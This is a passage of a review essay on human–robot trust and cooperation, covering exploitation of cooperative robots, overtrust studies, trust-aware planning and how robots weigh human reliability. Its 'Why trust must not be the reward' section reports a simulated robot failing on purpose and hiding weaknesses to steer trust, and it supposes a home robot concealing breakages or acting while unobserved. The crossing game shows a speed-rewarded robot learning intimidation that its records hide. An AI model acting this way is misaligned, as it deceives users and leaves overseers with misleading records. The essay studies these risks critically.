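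People who lose something themselves may be less impressed. In *Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025), 48 people bet chocolate coins on the position of a card. One robot, resembling a desk lamp, acted as dealer and another gave tips. For half the players, the tips were right nine times and then wrong in the final double-or-nothing round, so they lost all their winnings. Of these 24 players, 18 talked about the robots' intentions in interviews, and 16 of them said the robots had conspired against them. Only two called the tip a mistake. The 24 misled players also rated the advising robot as less competent, and expressed more negative attitudes to robots in general, than the players who got ten good tips.

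The experiment encouraged suspicion, because the two lamps turned to each other after the final loss and made the same cheerful movement. It also measured attitudes immediately, while people were still annoyed. Even so, it gives makers reason to worry about errors that benefit the robot. If the helper robot miscounts the pieces at draughts, the grandmother will probably forgive a mistake in her favour more readily than one in the robot's favour. Tests of the game should therefore record who gains from each error, and the robot should correct itself aloud when it notices one.

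### Who takes advantage of a cooperative machine

Most evidence on exploitation comes from games played for money. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 from an earlier study in the United States. Each played a single game online, against either another person or an AI agent described as sensitive to the results of its choices in much the way people are. About two-thirds played a trust game. The first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chose between 70 points each and keeping 100 points while the first player got none. The rest played a prisoner's dilemma.

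| Share who cooperated | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Most Americans trusted the AI agent. As first players, 78% took the risk of passing it the decision, about the same share as in Japan. But they took advantage of it when it had already cooperated and they could keep the money. Americans who exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.5 after exploiting a person. Japanese players rated theirs at 2.5 after exploiting an AI agent, and about the same after exploiting a person. Guilt may explain the difference in behaviour, but the study shows only a correlation.

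The data can't establish the claim in the paper's summary that exploitation of machines is absent in Japan. With this many participants, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one it observed there. The trust game results give good support to the narrower claim that people in Japan exploit machines less than Americans do, while the prisoner's dilemma results give it weak support.

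An earlier experiment found no such national difference. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) had 945 people in the two countries play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner that had a Japanese or an American face on screen. Players were told that the partner was a human or a machine, but it was always the same tit-for-tat program. When the face came from the other culture, people in both countries cooperated less with the supposed machine (34% of rounds) than with the supposed human (41%). There was no gap when the face matched their own culture, or when the partner smiled after mutual cooperation and looked regretful after exploiting the player. The repeated game may explain some of the disagreement between the studies, because players who expect more rounds have reasons to cooperate that players in a one-off game lack.

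No one in either study faced a physical robot. The AI agent in the 2025 games also earned points that benefited no one, whereas a delayed courier robot keeps a customer waiting. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew its winnings went to a person. A notice on the helper robot saying it is carrying a neighbour's medicine might therefore get it through a crowd more easily than a smiling face would. This is a guess worth testing, and the notice has the advantage of being true.

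### Children who block the way

Children can exploit a robot's politeness without gaining any time or money from it. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes children in a shopping centre who insulted a robot, repeatedly stood in its path and sometimes kicked and punched it. Separate interviews with 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused a robot in a shopping centre suggest why. Most were curious about how the robot would react or enjoyed the abuse, and most thought of it as human-like. About half believed that it could perceive the abuse. Making a robot look more human may therefore do little to protect it.

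One remedy, as the title of the 2015 paper indicates, is for the robot to get away. Another is to make the game dull. When children mistreated a prototype with a shell, it pulled in its head and limbs and stopped interacting for a while. In an early test this reduced the abuse, provided the pause was the right length, and the children stayed interested in the robot. Both remedies interrupt the robot's work. They can also go wrong at home, where the six-year-old may want the robot to leave. If he blocks the hallway and the robot retreats, he gets what he wanted and will presumably do it again. In that case it makes more sense for the robot to stop, say once where it needs to go, and call one of his parents if he doesn't move.

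### The crossing game

On a pavement, a robot and the pedestrians around it affect each other's behaviour. A small game, in which all the numbers are illustrative, shows how. The robot and a pedestrian meet where only one of them can pass. The pedestrian's costs are as follows.

| | Robot yields | Robot keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps aside** | 2 | 2 |
| **Pedestrian walks on** | 0 | 40, a near-collision |

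If the robot refuses to yield with probability q, a pedestrian who keeps walking has an expected loss of 40q, while one who steps aside always loses 2. Stepping aside is therefore better when q is above 0.05. A robot that refuses just over 5% of the time makes people clear a path for it, even though it would have yielded to nearly 95% of them.

Now suppose that the robot loses 3 units each time it waits and learns only from its own delay. Over 100 encounters, a robot that always yields loses 300 units. A robot that refuses to yield in six of every 100 encounters still waits in the other 94 at first, and its refusals cause six near-collisions, in which pedestrians lose a total of 240 units. Once people learn to expect refusals, they all step aside. The robot then loses nothing, while pedestrians lose 200 units per 100 encounters. Because there are no more near-collisions, the company's records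 would show a faster robot with an excellent safety record.

A penalty for near-collisions may fail to prevent this. Suppose the robot loses 60 units for each near-collision. If 6 of its first 100 encounters are near-collisions and it loses 3 units in each of the other 94, it loses 642 units in total, more than twice the 300 it would have lost by always yielding. But if people learn to step aside during those 100 encounters, it loses nothing afterwards. After 300 encounters, its total loss is still 642, while a robot that always yields has lost 900. A learner that judges each encounter separately would never discover this long-term advantage. A maker that compares versions of its software over months of fleet data could select the intimidating version without noticing why it does better.

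The remaining danger falls on people who can't easily step aside. A wheelchair user may have to go back to the last dropped kerb, a loss of perhaps 30 units instead of 2. She does better to keep going unless the robot refuses to give way in more than 75% of encounters, so with a robot that refuses in 6%, she keeps going and risks a near-collision. If one encounter in 100 is with a wheelchair user, 10,000 encounters produce six near-collisions, all with wheelchair users. The reassuring overall rate of six in 10,000 hides a rate of six in 100 among wheelchair users.

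Real pedestrians don't know q, and most have met the robot only a few times. Being forced back once in 20 encounters is already a rate of 5%, and hearing about a neighbour's bad experience may have the same effect as being forced back. Because the robots in a fleet look alike, one pushy robot can make people step aside for all of them. Heimann Saadon and colleagues warn that if delivery robots communicate in ways pedestrians can't interpret, people may also think the robots are colluding to get priority on busy streets.

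A city where people complain about robots obstructing wheelchairs, as they have in Los Angeles, could ask robot operators to record who gave way in each encounter, how early, and whether the person was using a wheelchair or pushing a pram. The records would help show whether pedestrians there have learned to step aside.

### What each remedy costs

The table applies the same illustrative costs to 100 encounters that take place after people have got used to the robot. The assumptions are that the fixed rule gives each side priority half the time, and that the referee handles ten encounters, each costing the robot 10 units.

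| Approach | Cost to pedestrians | Cost to the robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for speed only | 200 | 0 | It works by intimidation |
| Always yield | 0 | 300 | The robot can get stuck in a crowd, and anyone can hold it up |
| Fixed priority rule | 100 | 150 | Both sides have to know the rule and interpret the situation the same way |
| Double penalty for delay imposed on others | 0 | 300 | The robot has to detect delays that people try to avoid |
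| Human referee for difficult cases | 0 | 370, plus wages | It is slow, and the referee may favour the company |

Intimidation produces the smallest total loss. The pedestrian loses 2 by stepping aside and the robot loses 3 by waiting, so if the robot's time counts as much as the pedestrian's, the pedestrian should make way. A maker who disagrees has to give people's time more weight, and should say so openly. Giving it more weight seems justified, because bystanders didn't ask for the robot and gain nothing from its delivery.

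A delay penalty works only if it gives enough weight to the pedestrian's delay. If the robot loses 2 units when somebody steps aside and 3 when it waits, it will still go first. To make it wait, the penalty has to count each unit of the pedestrian's delay as more than 1.5 units of the robot's own. At double weight, the robot loses 4 units by going first, so it waits. It would still try to go first when waiting carried an unusually large penalty, for instance when it was blocking a queue of people behind it. In that case it should ask to pass, because somebody who moves after a polite request has had a chance to refuse.

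Measuring the delay is harder than choosing the weight. If a man sees the robot from 30 metres away and crosses the road to avoid it, the robot won't record him as delayed. The maker can estimate these delays by comparing how people walk along the same stretch of pavement with and without the robot, but this requires cameras or observers, which bystanders may also dislike.

Fixed rules are easier to check, and they suit competition that comes with the task. At home, the girl's scooter could get the socket first unless the robot's battery is too low for the evening tablet round. On the pavement, the robot could always back out for wheelchairs and prams, which would protect the people who fare worst in the crossing game. It would have to recognise wheelchairs and prams reliably, and it should back out when in doubt.

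A human referee is useful in situations that no rule anticipated, such as a robot and a wheelchair user stuck on either side of a parked bicycle. The remote operators who already take over from delivery robots could do this job. But if their employer judges them by delivery times, they have the same incentive to push ahead as a robot rewarded for speed. A robot that learns from their takeovers may then learn to push ahead too.

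Always yielding is the safest starting point for the helper robot's trips to the pharmacy. On most days the family can wait for a late prescription, and the robot can ask to pass or call an operator when it gets stuck. Busy commercial couriers lose more by waiting, and how often people would exploit them probably varies from place to place. Karpus and colleagues suggest that driverless taxis might catch on in Tokyo before New York for this reason, if behaviour in their games carries over to the street. A company can measure how often local people exploit a robot that always yields before it allows any version to learn when to insist.

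## Matching people's trust to what the robot can do

A robot that behaves considerately on the pavement can still do harm at home if the family trusts it too much or too little. The grandmother may overtrust it by letting it manage her tablets when it often gets the time wrong, or undertrust it by insisting on carrying a glass that it would never have dropped. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) adopts Lee and See's model, in which trust should match what a system can do. Makers should therefore aim for calibrated trust, which sometimes means getting people to trust the robot less.

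*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) distinguishes a person's trust from the robot's trustworthiness. A maker can match trust to trustworthiness by improving the robot or by correcting what people expect of it. Giving the robot a warmer voice may well raise trust without doing either.

### How a good record can mislead

Take some illustrative numbers. The robot has fetched things for the grandmother 20 times and succeeded 18 times. She started with no idea how reliable it was, so any success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely to her (a uniform prior). She should now expect it to succeed with probability

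(18 + 1) / (20 + 2) ≈ 0.86.

Encouraged by this, she puts away her pill box and takes her tablets whenever the robot tells her to. Its reminders are right only 60% of the time. A right one is worth 1 to her and a wrong one costs her 4. If reminders are right with probability p, each is worth on average

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

which is positive only when p is above 0.8. She expects to gain about 0.3 from each reminder and actually loses 1.

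Her mistake is to treat the robot's fetching as evidence about its reminders. If she kept pooling the two and always found out when a reminder was wrong, her estimate would typically fall to 80% after seven reminders, with a loss of about 7. If nobody told her about the wrong reminders, her estimate would never fall.

A separate score for reminders would protect her better. She would start at 50% and wouldn't rely on the robot until it had got four reminders right in a row, which would raise her estimate to 83%. But a robot that is right 60% of the time gets its first four right in about one home in eight, so even a careful user can end up trusting it too much. A maker that has tested a thousand reminders knows much more than she can learn in a week, and it should tell her the success rate for each task.

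### Trust or only reliance

On one view, people can rely on a robot but can't trust it in the full sense, because that means counting on somebody's goodwill, and a machine has none. People rely on a shelf in the same way, and if it collapses they are annoyed but don't feel betrayed. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) take a similar view for practical purposes in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. They note that automation has no intentions and assume that people won't expect a robot to deceive them, so they treat trust as depending mainly on how able the robot seems.

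The opposing view starts from how people treat robots. *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often speak of reliance rather than trust when they study inanimate systems, but that users who see human qualities in a system shift back towards trusting it. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a human-like shape and way of moving lead people to assume intentions and understanding. The players who lost their chocolate coins to a pair of desk lamps mostly accused the lamps of conspiring, which presumes that the lamps could have been loyal.

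Those players may have been mistaken to treat a machine like a person. That explanation is less convincing for a robot that estimates how much a person trusts it and plans accordingly, because its behaviour does respond to trust. But responding to trust is not enough to show goodwill, since a confidence trickster does it too.

*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes trust in a robot's physical safety, in its reliability, and in the intentions of the robot or of the people who program and provide it. Tests can show whether a robot falls on people or forgets reminders, but not whether it also sends a grandmother's health data to her doctor without telling her, since a robot that does so may be working exactly as designed. Her family has to trust the company on that. The company should therefore publish the robot's error rates and make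 promises about data and loyalty in its own name, rather than have the robot say "You can trust me", which confuses the robot's reliability with the company's intentions.

The dispute also affects questionnaires. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) used one that covered five dimensions of trust and let people answer "Does Not Fit" if a term didn't seem to apply to the robot. Without that option, somebody who thinks a robot can't be sincere has to give it a low score for sincerity, which the maker may mistake for a complaint.

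### Asking, watching and raising the stakes

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people. Chen and colleagues used Muir's standard questionnaire, which includes items such as how far people can count on the robot to do its job, and averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Small changes in wording matter. In pilot studies for *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) found that some people who disagreed with "I trusted the robot" seemed to mean that they actively distrusted it. The researchers added a third answer, that trust had played no part in the decision.

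A trust rating alone can't show whether a person's trust matches what the robot can do, because 6 out of 7 is too high for one robot and too low for another. It would be more useful to ask the grandmother how many of the next ten reminders she expects to be right and compare her answer with the robot's test record.

Researchers can also watch what people do. University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* describes an experiment in which a care robot interrupted 30 people while they were working with four warnings, such as that the oven was on, and left them to decide whether to act. Their responses show directly whether they rely on the robot, but they may have reasons other than trust. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) stationed a robot outside a student dormitory with controlled access, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Three of 16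 people on their own let it in, compared with ten of 14 groups, although the robot was no more trustworthy when it met a group.

Games with stakes allow finer measurement of trust, because people choose how much to risk. In *The Emotional Dilemma* (Becker, Rueda and colleagues, 2023), 41 people played 16 rounds with a humanoid robot. In each round, each player entrusted the other with one to ten coins, then decided whether to keep the coins they had received or return them, which gave the owner double. The robot returned the coins in every round except the eighth. In the next round, people playing with an unemotional version of the robot cut their average stake from about eight coins to six. Yet people returned the robot's coins as often as before, so a researcher who recorded only cooperation would have missed the loss of trust.

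The trust people report on questionnaires sometimes matches their behaviour. Robinette, Wagner and Howard asked people to find their way through simulated office mazes online. In each of two rounds, people could choose to use a robot guide. After poor guidance, about half reported less trust, and reported trust correlated strongly with the decision to use the robot (0.745, where 1 would be a perfect match). Reported trust and behaviour no longer matched when researchers used physical robots, smoke and other people's property.

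### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), participants followed a robot to a meeting room and later had to decide whether to follow it out of the building. In the main experiment, half the participants saw it navigate badly on the way to the room. According to *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016), the robot, which a hidden researcher controlled, went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

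While participants sat reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red lights, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it make a mistake a few minutes earlier.

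The research, including some smaller follow-up tests, involved 42 volunteers, most of them students. Telling people that the robot had broken down didn't stop them following it. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure for people under time pressure. It was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and several participants mentioned the sign as a reason for following it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports less alarming explanations that the researchers also considered. Participants may have known that they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Weerawardhana and colleagues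 add that the researchers asked people directly whether their choice showed that they trusted the robot, which may have suggested the answer.

Weerawardhana and colleagues showed 46 people videos of two robots giving instructions and asked whether they would comply, and why. In a fire, 93% said they would follow a robot with a human-like upper body, and 79% would follow a small box on wheels. When asked to hand over their identity card, 25% said they would give it to the larger robot and 38% to the box. One reason people gave for obeying the larger robot was that its broad shoulders made it look like a policeman, and some would comply with the box because it was cute, but neither trait shows that a robot can lead people out of a fire.

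The evacuation experiment is therefore strong evidence that people comply with a robot, and weaker evidence that they trust it. Compliance matters more for safety. A maker can't assume that people will ignore a helper robot in an emergency because they have seen it make mistakes. Unless the maker has tested the robot as an evacuation guide, the robot should repeat the alarm, point to the usual exit and move out of the way.

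### Orange juice in the plant pot

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), 40 people aged 19 to 60 each visited a realistic home to have lunch with a supposed friend. The friend was out, and the friend's robot met them instead. For one group the robot worked properly. For the other it sometimes carried out the wrong choice and drove in the wrong direction. The robot then made some odd requests. It asked the visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, and it gave them the friend's password.

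People rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy but complied with it about as often as with the working one. Cision's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, a university press release, says that almost 90% followed the robot's instructions. That figure can't apply to every request, since only 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice. Whether people could undo the result significantly affected their willingness to comply.

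When asked to explain themselves, 26 of the 40 participants gave answers that Salem and colleagues classed as "autopilot", such as that they felt they had to follow instructions. Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and the researchers suspect that this also influenced others who didn't mention it, since nobody asked about it directly. They also concede that an ethics committee is unlikely to approve a study with real danger, so participants may always feel safe.

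Despite these reservations, the study shows how relying on a questionnaire could mislead a maker. From the low ratings, the maker would conclude that users were wary of the faulty robot and would check its instructions. A safer design makes the robot ask for a second person's agreement before anything irreversible, such as throwing away post.

### Robots that speak through language models

Fluent speech gives people new reasons to trust a robot, most of which have little to do with its reliability. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of robots that use large language models, reports that personalisation, awareness of social norms and human-likeness all make people more willing to trust. But the models also produce false statements and reason inconsistently, and users can't easily tell when this happens. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of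 a robot that made small talk, one participant asked whether it was the robot from a nearby building, and it replied that it probably was. If the grandmother asks whether she has had her morning tablets, an answer produced the same way could lead her to miss a dose or take a second one. The robot should answer such questions from its log and say when the log has no entry.

Wang and colleagues showed 176 people a video in which a robot, using a script rather than a language model, told a fictional user that her tablets were due at 4 pm, although she remembered 5 pm. When asked what they would do in her place, 113 said they would take the tablets at the robot's time and 53 at the remembered time. The video never established who was right, so following the robot wasn't necessarily a mistake. More worryingly, people often followed it even when they suspected that it was malfunctioning or that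 somebody had interfered with it.

In half the videos, the robot backed up its claim with system records showing that somebody had changed the schedule through a shared family account. This altered what people thought had happened. Without the records, 50% blamed the user's own memory and 5% thought that another person had changed the information, compared with 22% and 35% with the records. Among those who chose one of the two times, 73% followed the robot without the records and 63% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. (Whether the robot should have accepted the new time from that account is a question of whom it should believe.)

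The clearest evidence on how people learn to distrust a bad adviser comes from text chats. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with a language model. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better. People tended to rely on the model heavily at first, and to rely on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

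Many household tasks provide this feedback at once, because the grandmother can see whether the robot has brought her glasses or somebody else's. If the robot reminds her to take a tablet at the wrong time, the mistake may have no visible effect for weeks. The robot can supply the missing feedback by checking its reminders against the prescription every evening and telling the grandmother and her daughter about any mismatch.

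Giving people more information doesn't necessarily help them choose. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave people advice that was right 75% of the time. They followed right advice in 68% of cases with one interface and 77% with a richer one, but with the richer one they also rejected wrong advice less often, in 35% of cases instead of 44%. If following right advice gains 1 point and following wrong advice loses 4, as in the tablet example, then over 100 decisions people using the richer interface would gain about 7 points from extra right choices and lose about 8 from extra wrong ones.

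### Planning with a hidden level of trust

A robot can try to account for people's trust when it plans. Chen and colleagues built a planner for a robot arm that works with a person to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for an object, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object. The robot and the person score points together as follows.

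| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot can't observe trust, so it treats trust as a hidden state and estimates a probability for each level from 1 to 7.

1. It predicts how likely the person is to step in for each object at each level of trust.
2. It reaches for an object and sees what the person does. If she lets it reach for the glass, high trust becomes more probable.
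3. It shifts its estimate according to the outcome. If θ is the current level of trust, the new level is αθ + β plus some random variation, where α and β depend on what happened and to which object. Success raises trust, failure lowers it, and stepping in leaves it the same or slightly lower.
4. It picks the next object by comparing expected total points, including the points that a change in trust would bring later.

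Chen and colleagues estimated the numbers in this model from 222 people who did the task online. In their formula for step 1, the chance that the person lets the robot continue is

S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure), with S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where b is her belief that the robot will succeed with that object, and rises with trust. If b is 0.5, an illustrative value, she lets the robot take a bottle 62% of the time but the glass only 5% of the time. If b for the glass rises to 0.9, she lets it take the glass 86% of the time. The robot therefore does best to start with the bottles, which people let it take even when they trust it little, and to leave the glass until last.

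Chen and colleagues tested this order in two experiments, one with 201 people online and one with 20 people and a real arm. They compared it with a planner that had no trust model and reached for the glass first. Teams with the trust model scored significantly more points in both experiments. With the real arm, people stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can. Average trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, though, so the gain came mainly from reaching for the glass at a better moment. The robot never failed in either experiment, so extra trust was harmless.

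A later planner, in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), similarly treats trust as hidden and links it to people's decisions to take over. Both planners represent trust as a single quantity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is serious in a home. A helper robot that started with easy fetching to win the grandmother's confidence would also raise her confidence in its reminders, so it needs a separate estimate of her trust for each task.

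### Why trust must not be the reward

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass nine times in ten. If the planner aims for points, the robot first reaches for the can to find out how much the person trusts it. If she lets it continue, it fails with the bottles on purpose, so that she will trust it less and step in when it reaches for the glass. The deliberate failures lose few points, partly because the simulation cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3.

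When the planner aims for trust, the robot reaches for the glass first. People trust the robot least at the beginning, so they are most likely to step in then, and if they do, they don't see it fail. If they let it continue, the failure comes before there is much trust to lose. The planner chose this order because people lose much more trust when they see a failure than when they step in, although nobody programmed the robot to conceal its weakness. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the trust-seeking robot averaged −1.65 points and the points-seeking one −1.36.

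A home robot has many more ways to do this. If its reward were the grandmother's trust rating, it might keep to tasks it found easy, attempt difficult ones while everyone was out, or clear up a broken cup without mentioning it. It could also learn to explain less, because a robot that escapes blame loses less trust. In the tablet experiment, people who heard no explanation more often blamed the user's memory.

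Rewarding a robot for keeping a user's trust close to its real reliability wouldn't be safe, because the robot could close the gap by becoming less reliable. Makers should reward results that somebody else can check, and use the estimate of the user's trust only to decide when the robot should explain, warn or hand over control. They should record failures using sensors and logs that the learned policy can't edit.

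Deliberate failure would be a poor way to warn a family, even though it scored better, because it is deceptive and makes the robot worse at things it can do. Chen and colleagues considered it because their arm couldn't speak. The helper robot can speak, so it can say that it usually drops wine glasses and ask somebody to take this one. In experiments in *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), a planner that aligned the person's and the robot's beliefs about each other's intentions and abilities increased both team performance and trust.

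### Apology, explanation and less autonomy

The timing of a robot's failures affects how much it must do to repair trust. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which early failures reduced trust far more than later ones. Salem and colleagues cite an argument that many small errors can do more lasting damage to trust than a single large one. A robot that misses one reminder a week may therefore need to do more than apologize each time.

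Apologies seem to improve how people feel about a robot more than how reliable they think it is. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people did construction-style tasks with a robot that responded to its errors with facial and audio expressions. Afterwards they felt better about the interaction, but their belief in the robot's reliability only partly recovered. Optimistic participants forgave a single error whether or not the robot apologised, while pessimistic ones wanted to see it do the task properly. The coin-playing robot also expressed regret after keeping its partner's coins, saying that it had perhaps tried too hard to maximise its own. Stakes still fell in the next round, but without a silent robot for comparison, we can't tell whether they would have fallen further had it said nothing.

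An emotional apology can also put pressure on people. In an experiment described by Robohub, a humanoid dropped an egg and showed regret. When it later asked participants a question, some hesitated to say no in case they upset it, one complained of emotional blackmail and another lied to it. According to TechRadar's *We lie to robots to spare their nonexistent feelings, research finds*, people preferred the expressive robot that made mistakes to one that finished the task 50% faster. A grandmother who has grown attached to her robot may find it especially hard to refuse. The robot should therefore say what went wrong and what it will do about it, without a sad face, and it should never ask for forgiveness or another chance.

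Explanations are useful if they help a person decide what to do next. The records in the tablet experiment helped people identify a likely cause, but most still believed the time the robot gave. An explanation such as "the schedule changed yesterday" doesn't tell the grandmother whether to believe the schedule. The robot could add that it doesn't know which time is right, and that she should wait until her daughter or the pharmacist has checked.

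Of the ways to restore trust, reducing the robot's autonomy has the least experimental support, but it doesn't depend on changing anyone's feelings. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* reports that after as few as two errors, people became less willing to give the robot the task again. It recommends that repeated errors automatically make the robot verify its work, ask a person to confirm, or switch to a safer method. In the tablet example, if the daughter confirmed each reminder on her phone and caught three errors in four, reminders would be right 90% of the time instead of 60%. Each would then be worth an average of 0.5 to the grandmother instead of −1, not counting the daughter's effort. However much the family has come to like the robot, it should keep asking for confirmation until a long test shows that its unassisted reminders are right clearly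 more than 80% of the time.

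## Deciding whom the robot should believe

In the tablet experiment, the system's records showed a change made through a shared family account. A robot that accepts every such change treats a daughter who has just spoken to the doctor the same as a six-year-old playing with her phone. To tell them apart, it needs to estimate how reliable each person is.

A robot that counts every reaction equally learns most from whoever reacts most often. Suppose it starts giving the cat a second meal in the afternoon. Each week the mother scolds it twice (−1 each time), and the boy, who likes watching the cat eat, praises it ten times (+1 each time). The learned score for the second meal settles near (10 − 2)/12 ≈ 0.67, so the robot keeps overfeeding the cat. Counting each person once would produce a tie, so the robot has to learn that the boy is a poor guide to what the cat needs.

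If he knows the cat has already eaten, he is deliberately teaching the robot something false. The grandmother also gives it wrong information, but she does so because she forgets, and the robot shouldn't respond to them in the same way.

*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "artificial trust" for a robot's trust in others. It reviews 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that tested a mathematical model of artificial trust or of people's trust in machines. In one example, a person helping a robot to set the table often drops the dishes, so the robot offers to carry them and suggests that the person fetch the cutlery.

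### Trust as risk

*The Role of Trust and Relationships in Human-Robot Social Interaction* (Wagner, 2009) starts from an outcome matrix, the kind of table used for the dinner table game. Suppose the grandmother asks the robot for her glasses and says they are in the kitchen. The robot's illustrative payoffs are as follows.

| | She is right | She is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot looks in the kitchen** | 10 | −2 |
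| **Robot searches every room** | 4 | 4 |

Wagner's algorithm takes such a matrix and checks whether the situation calls for trust. It does if all four of these conditions hold.

1. The other person doesn't act first, so the robot can't know what it is relying on. For a statement, the equivalent is that the robot has to choose before it can find out whether the statement is true.
2. The result of the trusting action depends heavily on the other person. Here it is 10 or −2.
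3. The result of the alternative hardly depends on the other person. Here it is 4 either way.
4. Trusting brings the best result if it works out and the worst if it doesn't.

Wagner then measures the trust required as a risk, which is the possible loss multiplied by its probability. The grandmother has been right about where things are in six of ten cases, so with a uniform prior, the probability that she is right this time is (6 + 1)/(10 + 2) ≈ 58%. The possible loss is 12 and the probability that she is wrong is about 42%, so the risk is 5. Looking in the kitchen therefore brings 10 − 5 = 5 on average, compared with 4 for searching every room, so the robot should try the kitchen first. Searching every room would be better if the probability that she is right fell below 50%.

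In Wagner's laboratory test, a small wheeled robot guarded a mock prison and chose between two human partners. The fast partner would chase an escaping prisoner 90% of the time but help in a riot only 10% of the time, while the strong partner would chase 10% of the time and help in a riot 90% of the time. The robot averaged 10.57 points over 20 trials when it chose the partner it could trust most for the task, compared with −7.24 over 20 trials in which it ignored the partner when choosing what to do. The test shows that a robot scores higher when it knows whom to trust, but Wagner gave it the correct probabilities, so the test doesn't show that a robot can learn them itself.

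People are harder to judge when they are inconsistent. In a simulation, another of Wagner's algorithms needed more than 100 encounters to reach a conclusion about a partner's motive, such as getting the most for itself. It was right 92.5% of the time when the motive never changed. Its accuracy fell to 48.9% when the partner acted on a different motive in one encounter out of five, so a person's occasional bad moods could easily confuse it.

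### Helpers and trickers

For *Would a robot trust you?* (2019), Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues built a system that learns about each person from experience. They tested it on Pepper, a humanoid robot, with a game that psychologists had used to study distrust in children.

1. A person puts a sticker in one of two places and tells the robot where to look. Helpers always tell the truth and trickers never do.
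2. For six rounds, the robot follows the advice and records whether the sticker was there.
3. From these records it builds a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. The network connects what the person believes, what the person says, what the robot believes and what it does. Each person has a separate network, which the robot retrieves by recognising their face.
4. In later rounds, the robot works out which place is more likely given the advice, looks there and adds the result to the person's record.

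After the six rounds, the robot gave a 65% probability that the sticker was where a helper pointed, and a 35% probability that it was where a tricker pointed. When a tricker advised it, it therefore looked in the other place and found the sticker. Another version of the robot couldn't represent a person saying something they didn't believe. It gave the tricker's advice a 65% probability of being right and was deceived. In the original experiment with 90 children aged three to five, only the five-year-olds distinguished helpers from trickers.

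The game has only two hiding places, so somebody who is always wrong is as useful as somebody who is always right. In a house with 20 places to leave a pair of glasses, a lie rules out only one. Vinanzi and colleagues say the robot can distinguish a trick from an error by estimating what a person believes, but their experiment included no honest mistakes, because everyone knew where the sticker was. The robot therefore treats wrong advice as deception, and would presumably class a person with memory loss as a tricker.

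A patient liar could also fool the robot. It starts to distrust someone only when their misleading answers outnumber their helpful ones, so a person who had given it 30 honest answers could then mislead it about 30 times.

When it meets a stranger, the robot builds a network from its memories of other people. Each memory gets a weight

v = |I − H| / (Δt + 1),

where I is how surprising the event was, H is the average surprise in that person's record, and Δt is the time since it happened. The robot forgets memories with very low weights and makes extra copies of those with high ones. If somebody is right nine times out of ten, the formula gives a wrong answer nine times the weight of a right one of the same age, and the robot remembers it about nine times as long. In simulations, robots that had mostly met trickers tended to distrust the next stranger, and robots that had mostly met helpers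 tended to trust them.

### Matching abilities to tasks

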